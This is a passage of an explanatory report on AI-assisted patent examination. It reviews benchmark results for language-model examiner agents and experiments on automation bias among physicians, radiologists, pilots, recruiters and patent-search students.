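| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6 | 41.4 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9 | 44.1 | 26.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6 | 35.5 | 21.8 | 19.5 |
| PatEx-Agent (small, trained for the task) | 82.9 | 38.7 | 23.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (the same model before training) | 69.7 | 23.2 | 12.1 | 12.0 |

The largest loss occurs at retrieval, where Claude Opus 5 missed 51% of the cited documents. Its recall fell another 13 points because it didn't open some documents it had retrieved, and only three more between opening documents and using them. DeepSeek's model lost 17 points by not opening documents it had found. In one case the paper describes, the agent had the examiner's document in its results, never opened it, and submitted an office action that lacked some of the legal grounds.

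More elaborate searching did not always find more. Among the first 100 results, BM25 alone found 24% of the cited patents, while an embedding model built for patents and Claude Opus 5 writing its own queries each found 46%. The agents had a weaker, general-purpose embedding tool. When the researchers gave the small untrained agent the patent-specific one, it retrieved slightly more of the cited documents but used slightly fewer. Training the small agent on about 3,000 search records from a larger model helped much more, raising its retrieval from 23.2% to 38.7%.

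Developers have since replaced several of the tested models. Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and the stronger Claude Fable 5.2, Moonshot has moved from Kimi K2.6, the version tested, to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba's flagship is now Qwen4-Max. The researchers tested no OpenAI or Google model as an examiner. Current systems may well do better, so the figures are more useful for showing where agents lose documents than for predicting how many a patent office's tool would lose today. The agents also worked alone, and only an experiment with people using AI patent search can show what a human user would recover.

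### Right decisions on the wrong evidence

Qwen3.6-27B had the highest decision accuracy in the test but used fewer than a fifth of the examiners' documents. Claude Opus 5 decided 87.0% of applications correctly but used only 32.4% of the cited documents on average. It can therefore have used the examiner's complete set in at most 32.4% of applications, so in at least 54.6% of applications it reached the examiner's decision without all of the examiner's evidence.

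Many of those decisions may be sound, because one good document can support a rejection and the agent may have found a different one. But the agent's legal grounds matched the examiners' less closely than its decisions did. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and extra grounds. The false rejection of the lamp claim over D1 would likewise count as a correct decision.

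Accuracy figures also need to be compared with a baseline. A program that answered "reject" to every application would have an accuracy equal to the share of rejections in the sample. In PatEx-Bench that share is probably high, because applicants usually narrow their claims only after a first rejection. If it were 85%, an agent with 87.0% accuracy would beat that program by only two points. The results table does not compare the models with this baseline, so 87.0% is weak evidence that an agent can judge patentability.

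The baseline can be calculated for *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from much the same team. The benchmark contains 1,075 office actions from the histories of 480 recent US patents. Of these, 587 were rejections, so always answering "reject" would be right 54.6% of the time. PatRe's own scoring is stricter and counts a final rejection in place of a non-final one as an error. Under that scoring, the best constant answer is "allow", which would be right 44.6% of the time. When the models had to pick the relevant references out of a mixed pool, only three of ten beat 44.6%, and the best scored 52.8%.

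A model can score well on novelty without seeing the prior art. Knappich and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge whether a claim was new over an earlier document, but gave it only the claim. It was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the best language model, which also read the earlier document. The classifier had apparently learned how applicants write. Applicants add limitations to get past a rejection, so words such as "wherein" and "characterized" suggest that a claim is the later, granted version. The researchers had already removed the most obvious clue, the length of the claim. The language models did about as well on the cases the classifier got wrong as on the rest, which suggests that they did not depend on the same clues.

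*Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025) found a similar pattern with older models. GPT-4o judged novelty correctly in 72.9% of cases from the claim alone. When the models also had the passages the examiner had cited, none exceeded 62.4%. One of the researchers tried 20 cases of each kind and got 13 right without the passages and 12 with them.

### Examiner citations as an answer key

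The 48.7% retrieval figure means that the best agent missed about half of the documents examiners cited, which is not necessarily half of the relevant prior art, because an uncited document may be equally good or better. Suppose the examiner of the lamp application had cited D1 and D3 but missed D2, the one document that defeats the claim on its own. An agent that found only D2 would score zero, while an agent that returned only D1 and D3 would score 100% despite missing the same document as the examiner.

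Examiners have no reason to cite every suitable document once they have enough for a rejection, so some of the agents' apparent misses are probably cases where they chose a different suitable document. Measuring how many would require experts to read the documents that the agents chose but the examiners did not cite. The quality scores can't answer this question because they also use the examiner's office action as the reference. Three language models graded each draft against it, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also among the models under test.

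The problem extends to individual passages. Knappich and colleagues point out that a citation is good evidence that a passage discloses a feature, but a missing citation is poor evidence that it does not. Even in the same European examination, the search report and the more detailed opinion can cite very different passages. Only 19% of the passages cited in the search reports also appeared in the opinions, largely because the reports combine citations for several claims and give broad ranges of paragraphs.

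PatEx-Bench is also easier than real searching in one respect, because the researchers made sure its collections contained every cited document. It leaves out earlier US applications that the office published only after the later application was filed. As examiners rely more on Similarity Search, their citations will increasingly consist of documents that an AI tool can find. Future benchmarks built on those citations could then give higher scores to new tools that miss the same documents as Similarity Search. Estimating how many documents a tool misses in live work requires a method that does not depend on what examiners happened to cite.

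### Comparing a claim with a document already in hand

Some tests skip the search and give the model the right document, or a short list that includes it. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) drew on 8,143 US examination records and found that language models were relatively good at picking out relevant documents and paragraphs, but weak at judging novelty and obviousness. The models chose from only eight candidates, which helps to explain why retrieval looked so much easier than in PatEx-Bench.

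FiNE-Patents tests how well models find relevant passages within a single document. The best workflow split the claim into features and had the model search for each one separately. It found 39% of the passages that examiners had cited for a feature, and 17% of the passages it returned were among those cited. Some of the other passages it returned may have been valid alternatives.

This procedure produces something close to a claim mapping, and it greatly improved the models' ability to identify the new features, but it made their overall verdicts worse. The largest model's accuracy in judging whether the whole claim was new fell from 69.1% to 63.3%, and it called only 30% of claims novel, when half were. A smaller model called 88.5% novel. Giving the smaller model the examiner's own passages did not help either, so its main difficulty was deciding what the passages disclosed. A reviewer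 could easily assume that a conclusion beneath a detailed table of features is more reliable than a one-line answer, but in this test it was less reliable.

When Ikoma and Mitamura gave models the cited passages, the best one, Llama 3 70B, usually erred by calling claims novel. It recognised only a third of the claims that examiners had rejected as not new. The researchers read 20 of its explanations and found six wrong answers, all of which wrongly called a claim novel. In three of the six, the passage implied the feature that the model had judged missing, but did not state it. One of these claims required a memory system to create and store parity data, which computers use to detect errors. The earlier document described only a data transfer that implied this step.

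A seventh explanation was wrong, although the model correctly answered that the claim was novel. The claim included a "latent modification instruction", and the examiner had treated the earlier document's "speculative instruction prefix" as an example of one. The model did not identify the narrower term as falling within the broader one, but the claim was novel for other reasons.

The models in that study are several generations old, and newer ones should recognise more of these relationships. The direction of the errors is harder to predict. In FiNE-Patents, one model that answered without extended reasoning classified only 3.2% of claims as novel, and the models in PatRe tended to reject applications that examiners had allowed. To correct for a tool's bias, a reviewer therefore needs to know how that tool tends to err with its current instructions.

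### Office actions that read better than they reason

PatRe asked models to write whole office actions under three conditions: with no prior art, with the references from the real examination, and with a pool that mixed real references with other documents from a BM25 search. A language model graded the drafts from 1 to 10. In the mixed-pool condition, GPT-5-mini scored 8.69 for language style and 3.43 for soundness. Three doctoral students in intellectual property also graded a sample, without knowing which model had written each draft. They scored style lower than the language model did, but still well above soundness. The best model in their sample averaged 6.55 for style and 2.71 for soundness.

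The models' errors varied by legal ground. For obviousness, they missed only 7.6% of the rejections that examiners had made, but they raised the ground in 47.6% of cases where the examiner had not. For novelty, both error rates were high. The models missed 40.3% of examiners' rejections and raised the ground in 47.5% of cases where the examiner had not. Supplying the right references made the models' legal grounds more accurate but did not consistently improve their decisions. Without references, models often invented citations.

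Some of the published examples contain obvious mistakes. One draft rejects claims 1 to 20 of an application with 12 claims. Another rejects all 30 claims of a gaming patent, then lists claims 1 and 26 as ready for allowance. Other mistakes would take more work to find. In the first example, the model combined a document on a prefabricated building with one on an adjustable construction support to reject a system for covering an orchestra pit. A reviewer would have to read both documents to see whether they supported the combination.

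The models were far better at answering an office action than at writing one. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.18 for its replies on the applicant's behalf, against 4.89 for its office actions when it had the real references. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between responding to stated objections and discovering the problems. PatRe used small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its error rates probably overstate those of current systems. The gap between style and soundness matters more for reviewers than the error rates, because it means they can't judge whether a rejection is sound by how well it is written.

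### Simulated examiners and the threat of an audit

In *The Patent Lottery* (November 2026), Jang, Zidny and colleagues tested how far a model's decision depends on its instructions. They created 14 simulated examiners from one language model, Qwen3-235B, by varying five settings such as strictness and readiness to combine documents. Each examined the same 100 applications, all of which had gone to appeal at the USPTO, with the prior art supplied. The share of favourable outcomes (a grant or an invitation to amend) ranged from 7.0% for the strictest profile to 99.5% for the most lenient.

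The prompt for strict examiners included the statement that when evidence is ambiguous, "rejection serves the public interest", so their harshness mainly shows that the model followed instructions, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the effect is more informative, as is the finding that the examiners disagreed most about obviousness. In one case, a lenient and a strict examiner reached opposite conclusions on the same documents, and both explanations earned full marks on a checklist for legal coherence. A reviewer who saw only one would probably find it convincing.

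Coherence was hard to judge, as one AI grader found 97.9% of the explanations coherent and another found 70.1%. The stricter grader's most common complaint was that the simulated examiners had denied novelty by combining documents or by calling a feature an obvious variant, even though a claim lacks novelty only if a single document discloses every feature of it. The simulation also had no separate step for deciding whether the subject matter was eligible for a patent. Eligibility was an issue in 29 of the appeals, and the simulated examiners raised it in one.

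Jang and colleagues then tested a warning about oversight on 50 of the cases. They told the model that a supervisor had to approve allowances and that random audits recorded missed grounds for rejection as permanent defects. They also told it that wrongful allowances would count against the examiner, whereas an appeal could correct a wrongful rejection. Favourable outcomes fell by 13 to 21 percentage points for the four moderate profiles, including one that fell from 53% to 32%. The strict profiles already had too few favourable outcomes to fall much, and the most lenient profile fell only from 100% to 97%.

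The experiment provides evidence about a language model, not about people. The model has no career to protect, and the warning described allowances as the riskier choice, so a model following its prompt would reject more often. The experiment measured how often the simulated examiners rejected applications, but not whether the additional rejections were correct. It still gives a patent office a reason to test the wording of its prompts, since a paragraph about audits could change the recommendations that examiners receive even when the prior art stays the same.

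### The errors a reviewer has to catch

The table lists the errors from the most visible to the least, using the lamp where possible.

| What exposes the error | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading the draft | It rejects claims that do not exist, or rejects and allows the same claim. |
| Looking up the citation | The document does not exist, or the cited paragraph of D1 describes a button and not a delay. |
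| Reading the rest of the document | The mapping says that D2 lacks a fixed delay because the model did not connect it with "preset interval". |
| Working through the legal reasoning again | The draft calls the claim obvious over D1 and D3, and a different prompt would have produced an equally fluent argument against. |
| Checking the list of search results | The tool retrieved D2 but never opened it. The reviewer can discover this only if the office kept the list. |
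| Searching again, or considering grounds the draft does not mention | The tool never retrieved D2, or never asked whether the invention was eligible for a patent. |

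## Why reviewers accept automated suggestions

An examiner can find the false row about the delay in a few minutes by opening D1 at the cited paragraph. Experiments suggest that many qualified people would miss it, even after a warning that the system makes mistakes. Most of this research comes from medicine, aviation and recruitment, not patent offices. The closest parallel to an examiner reviewing a drafted rejection is a physician reviewing a language model's diagnosis. The physician has the training and evidence to check the diagnosis and reject it.

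### Physicians with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case or ignore it. Half had the recommendations as the model wrote them, and half had a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three other physicians, who did not know which version each participant had seen, graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

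The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Because both groups had sound advice in three of the cases, these averages understate the effect of the flawed advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained one. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups read it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

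The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study that suggests it is. Among the study's 223 health professionals, wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, which would make fewer mistakes of their own. That matters less here than in a benchmark, because the researchers planted the errors and measured how people responded to them. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw cues about how much to trust each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher,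 so the others could have done better.

### Both types of error in a simulated cockpit

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on errors of omission and commission. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

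The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. The aid also gave six false instructions that conflicted with the gauges or map, and students followed 65% of them. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others. Removing the aid would have eliminated the new errors but produced more errors in total. The students who used it guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed false ones. A reviewer's stated distrust of a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether they will check it.

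Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both types of error mainly by attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention from the one the machine seems to be handling to the others. They may then not look at contradictory evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. The review found this problem in experts as well as novices, and found that practice alone did not remove it. Even an examiner who opens D1 at the cited paragraph may therefore miss the evidence. If they expect to read about a delay, they could see the lamp "return to full brightness" and pass over the button.

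### Less attention after a run of correct answers

In a claim mapping, several correct rows often come before a wrong one. In the lamp example, the rows for the sensor and the dimming circuit cite passages of D1 that match the claim almost word for word. An examiner who has checked both may decide the third row needs less care.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct by design, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

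| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The drop would probably be a different size in practice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the AI system was simulated. Every radiologist also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show how well they would have read the same images without one.

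It also doesn't show that the ten correct suggestions caused the later errors, because every participant saw them. To isolate the effect of a run of correct suggestions, an experiment has to vary the order between participants. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment that did this with physicians. The order of correct and incorrect suggestions made no difference to whether they accepted the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey's account rests largely on tasks in which people monitor a machine continuously while doing something else. People may be less influenced by a run of correct answers when they decide case by case. An examiner does both kinds of work. Checking 40 rows of a mapping in an afternoon is closer to monitoring than deciding one disputed point of obviousness is.

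### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgement towards it. Unlike someone who simply accepts that answer, an anchored person may work through the problem and still end up too close to it. Dratsch and colleagues found signs of this when the supposed AI rated an image as more suspicious than it was. They measured how far radiologists' ratings leaned towards the suggestion, and the average was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Radiologists who simply copied the suggestion would also lean towards it, so the result suggests anchoring but does not prove it.

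The way people look for evidence may make them more inclined to accept a suggestion. The review of Alzheimer's diagnosis describes another study in which physicians were better at accepting correct suggestions than at rejecting incorrect ones. The review suggests that a proposed diagnosis inclines physicians towards information that confirms it. The Pakistani trial is consistent with this, because its graders marked the supporting and opposing evidence as well as the diagnosis, but the single combined score does not show which part got worse.

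In a claim mapping, the "yes" beside a feature is the anchor. An examiner who compares D1 with the claim unaided asks whether the document discloses a fixed delay. When the row is already filled in, the examiner can easily end up checking only whether anything is wrong with the cited paragraph, and one that mentions full brightness may seem good enough. A wrong "no" in D2's column could be more harmful because the examiner has no passage to read.

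The top document in a ranked list can act as an anchor too. If D1 is at the top and a European examiner adopts it as the closest prior art, the examiner will analyse how a designer would have replaced the button. The examiner could do this carefully without wondering whether another document already contained the timer.

### Stopping once something adequate turns up

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding the first. An examiner can make the same error when an early result is good enough to support a rejection. D1 and D3 together support a respectable argument for obviousness, so the examiner can write the rejection and has much less reason to look for D2. Skitka and her colleagues suggested in 1999 that automated cues have this effect, making people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they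 have. The passage is quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from breast cancer screening. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They interpreted 60 cases alone, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would miss 14 cancers. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Memory is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because remembering anything from the first round should have helped the readers.

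In the eye-tracking data, the readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times per second when the AI had missed the cancer, compared with 0.47 without AI. That rate fell by only about 6%, while detections fell by nearly half. The readers may have looked slightly less, but they probably also interpreted what they saw differently, treating a shadow as harmless because the system had not marked it.

Another eye-tracking study, by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, shows that AI also changes where people look. *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the system had marked and less on the rest of the breast. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that the 12 participants detected cancer more accurately overall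 with AI in a set of 150 examinations, half of which showed cancer. Narrowing a search helps when the tool marks the right place, but it does harm in cases like those that Taib and colleagues selected.

Examiners decide when to end an open-ended search, which neither study let participants do. A mammogram shows a limited area, so a missed cancer is still somewhere on the screen, whereas D2 is not on the examiner's screen if the tool did not retrieve it. An omission could therefore have a larger effect in patent searching, although an examiner also has far more time to try other queries.

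### Treating the system as an authority

People may also follow a system because they think it is better informed than they are, or because it seems to share responsibility for the result. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment with professional pilots in a flight simulation. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would confirm an engine fire. When the warning system gave a false fire warning during the flight, virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots maintained that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without further signs.

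The pilots knew the correct rule and did not apply it. Authority is one explanation, but a fire warning also requires a fast response, and some pilots may have preferred doing something to waiting. In Skitka's student experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both types, with a correlation of 0.66 for following false instructions. This does not show that the feeling caused the errors, because the students reported it after the flights and may have been describing what they had just done.

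Professionals also defer to a machine's reading in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases. The clinicians did much better than participants in most laboratory studies, which is a reason not to apply the laboratory percentages directly to working professionals.

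A patent office adds to a tool's authority by requiring examiners to use it. An examiner could reasonably assume that the office would require Similarity Search only if it worked well, and that nobody would blame them for missing a document that the tool had also missed. A draft in the format of an office action may have a similar effect because it looks like a colleague's finished work.

### Errors that are too rare to expect

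When a tool makes fewer errors, each remaining error is harder to notice. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, explains in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. He says about 0.4% of women screened for breast cancer have the disease, so a reader looks at hundreds of healthy images for each cancer.

Skitka's experiment can be read as a test of whether people miss more events when they rarely have to spot them unprompted. The students without an aid had to spot all 100 events themselves, so doing so was routine. Those with the aid had to spot only six unprompted, and they missed far more of those six than the students without it. The aid may have affected them in other ways too, so rarity is probably only part of the explanation.

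If a claim-mapping tool gets 2% of its rows wrong and each application needs ten rows, the examiner will see an average of one wrong row in every five applications. After several weeks of checks that nearly always confirm the tool's answer, checking may feel like a formality.

Most experiments include far more errors than this to measure the effect with few participants. The planted errors affected half of the physicians' cases and 30% of the radiologists' later images. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. A patent office is unlikely to keep using a tool that is wrong this often. With a more reliable tool, examiners would see fewer errors but might miss a larger share of them. The laboratory figures could therefore overstate the total harm but understate the chance that an examiner will miss any particular error.

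### How an examiner's task differs

The flight and mammography studies measured quick judgements. Students in the flight study had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the full version of Taib and colleagues' study took 25 seconds over an image with no AI marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more. A patent examiner has hours, can return to a document the next day, and will hear from the applicant about a wrong rejection, though not about a missed document.

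The physicians' work is closer to patent examination because they read text, weighed evidence on both sides and wrote a reasoned conclusion. But they had only about 12 minutes for each case, and the cases were fictitious, so no patient depended on the answer. The researchers also knew the right diagnosis, whereas no test result will ever confirm that a skilled person would have moved the timer from a porch lamp to a bicycle. This makes it harder for an examiner to learn from past mistakes about obviousness.

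### When it makes sense to stop checking

Accepting a suggestion without checking it can be reasonable. No examiner can repeat every search and reread every document, and a tool that required this would save no time. A reviewer gains from a further search when:

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the search changes the result, L is the loss that this avoids, and c is the cost of the search. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

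In the lamp case, another search will change the result only if the tool missed an important document, the examiner can find it in the time available, and it alters the decision. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 80%, the chance p that the search changes the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. Suppose the search would take three hours and a wrong grant would be as bad for the examiner as losing ten hours, perhaps because of rework and embarrassment. The expected benefit to the examiner is then 0.2 × 10, or two hours, so the examiner is better off skipping the search. But if a wrong grant would be as bad for the public as losing 100 hours, the expected benefit to the public is 20 hours, and the examiner should do the search.

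| Situation | p | L (hours) | p × L (hours) | c (hours) | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further search, counting the examiner's loss | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Further search, counting the public's loss | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| The same search after a much better tool | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Opening one cited paragraph, counting the examiner's loss | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.03 | Yes |

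The examiner who skips the search in the first row has estimated p correctly and weighed it against their own loss. This is not automation bias, so warning them about it would not help. With these figures, the examiner's interest conflicts with the public's whenever p is between 0.03 and 0.3. In practice, time pressure on examiners would affect c, and the true size of L varies greatly between patents, often in ways that nobody can predict during examination.

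Automation bias enters when the tool's output distorts the examiner's estimate of p. Suppose the examiner's own loss is 20 hours and p is still 0.2. The search is worth four hours and takes three, so even a purely self-interested examiner should do it. If the examiner sees a tidy ranked list and concludes that p is only 0.1, the search seems to be worth two hours and they skip it. An observer could not tell this from the deliberate choice in the first row, but the remedies differ. An examiner misled by the tool needs better information about it, while one who skips the search deliberately needs a reason to care about the public's loss.

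The last row of the table helps explain why errors of commission and omission may need separate treatment. Opening a cited paragraph takes two minutes, so it is worth doing even when errors are rare. A new search takes hours and will usually find nothing better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The formula predicts that a reasonable person would do this when c rises, but the deference could also reflect bias, because people who cannot easily check a system seldom discover its errors.

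### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua uses a similar calculation in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* to argue that a better AI system can produce worse decisions. In his model, a worker can follow the AI or make an effort, C, and be certain of the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, so the worker makes the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C. This is the condition p × L > c with L set at 1.

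In a simplified case, a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking, C, is 0.2, so checking has a value of 0.8. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it has an expected value of 0.75, so the worker checks and always decides correctly. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so the worker stops checking and is wrong in 15% of cases. The more accurate AI leaves the worker better off but makes the decisions worse. Decisions are least accurate when the AI is right just over 80% of the time, and a perfect AI would remove the problem. This result depends on the generous assumption that checking always leads to the right answer.

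To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability, which he could verify because he had built the applications from an international test of adult skills. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The analysis covered the other 32 and left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

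| AI assistance | AI's accuracy | Share of recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | about 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better AI | about 85% | about 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | over 99% | about 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI were slightly more accurate than those with the better one, but the one-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was larger, and at the edge of statistical significance, on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. There is stronger evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application, about ten seconds longer than anyone else. Those with the better AI took about as long as those with none, so the experiment shows that the weaker AI made people work harder but doesn't show that the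 better one made them careless.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". The recruiters may have responded to these phrases rather than to the systems' accuracy. He doubts that a repeat experiment would reproduce the difference in recruiters' accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in the time they took.

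A patent office should be cautious about concluding that a weaker search tool would be better, because Dell'Acqua's model assumes that an alert worker finds the right answer. An alert examiner can search for days without thinking to try the term "luminaire".

### Rejecting good advice

Collins's main objection is that the recruiters followed the AI too little. Those whose AI was right 85% of the time would have scored about 85% by accepting every recommendation. They scored 74.4%, so their interventions lowered their accuracy by more than ten points. The recruiters with the perfect AI lost even more, about 15 points, by rejecting about 15% of its recommendations. They did this even though they knew it was almost never wrong and had feedback to confirm it.

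Algorithm aversion is the unwarranted rejection of good automated advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term in a 2015 paper, where they found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are. Dell'Acqua's model implies that such distrust improves decisions because it makes workers check more often. That result depends on the model's assumption that checking always succeeds, but checking often failed in his own experiment.

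Physicians can underuse good advice too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Most of the model's advantage disappeared when physicians used it. They may have rejected good answers or asked poor questions, and the scores alone do not show which.

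*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that later studies suggest physicians may benefit more after training in AI. The physicians in Pakistan had such training, but it did not protect them when the advice was wrong. Training may make people more willing to accept AI advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

Whether people accept or reject too many suggestions appears to depend partly on their expertise. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their junior colleagues and did just as well when the suggestions were right, which is at least closer to appropriate reliance. The experienced recruiters trusted their own judgement whether or not it was better than the AI's, so they gained more than novices from the weaker AI but less from the perfect one. A likely reason for the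 difference is that the radiologists had spent years reading mammograms, while few recruiters had ever had to infer someone's mathematical ability from a short application and then found out whether they were right. For examiners, knowledge of the particular technology and feedback on past decisions might therefore matter more than seniority.

The type of error matters too. Taib and colleagues also included 14 healthy cases in which the AI had wrongly marked something. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI and 21% without it, so the false marks did not mislead them on balance. The system gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one healthy image with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, six of ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The same reassurance would be harmful if a search tool retrieved D2 but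 ranked it sixtieth, because the examiner might take the low rank as evidence that the document was irrelevant.

Reviewers also have trouble predicting which of a model's answers to doubt. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a preregistered experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks from Boston Consulting Group. AI assistance improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult. A claim-mapping tool could likewise be right about a complicated dimming circuit and wrong about a button. An examiner who had seen the tool fail on the button might then distrust its searches and dismiss D2 when it appeared at the top of the results under an unfamiliar name.

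## What studies of patent examination show

Findings from studies of patent examination are more mixed than those from experiments in medicine and aviation. Students who searched with an AI tool missed a decisive earlier patent more often than students who used conventional search, but flaws in the tool may explain this as much as the students' own mistakes. Working examiners rely mostly on documents they have found themselves, and they search less and grant more patents when they have less time. None of these studies measured automation bias among working examiners.

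### An experiment with a patent in different words

*Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, 2020) reports an experiment in which 221 business students faced a problem much like the bicycle lamp. With help from the USPTO, the researchers took five claims from a real application. One earlier patent should have defeated these claims, but it described the invention in different words, as D2 does. The researchers randomly gave each student either a machine-learning search tool or a Boolean one, so ability should not explain differences between the two groups. Half of the students also received advice from an expert patent examiner.

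The students who used machine learning cited documents whose wording was closer to the application's, but they found the decisive patent less often. In the lamp example, they would have been more likely to find D1 and less likely to find D2. This may be because a Boolean search requires users to choose search terms, which may prompt them to think of other words for a lamp. A tool that starts from the application produces a plausible list of documents without that step.

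Choudhury and colleagues trace the problem to what they call "input incompleteness". Software that searches from an application's text depends on the words the applicant chose, and an applicant who wants a patent has a motive to avoid words that lead to earlier inventions. The tool would then miss earlier inventions most often where the applicant had worked hardest to make an old idea sound new, and those are the applications an examiner most needs to catch. An applicant who uses unusual jargon could cause the same problem by accident.

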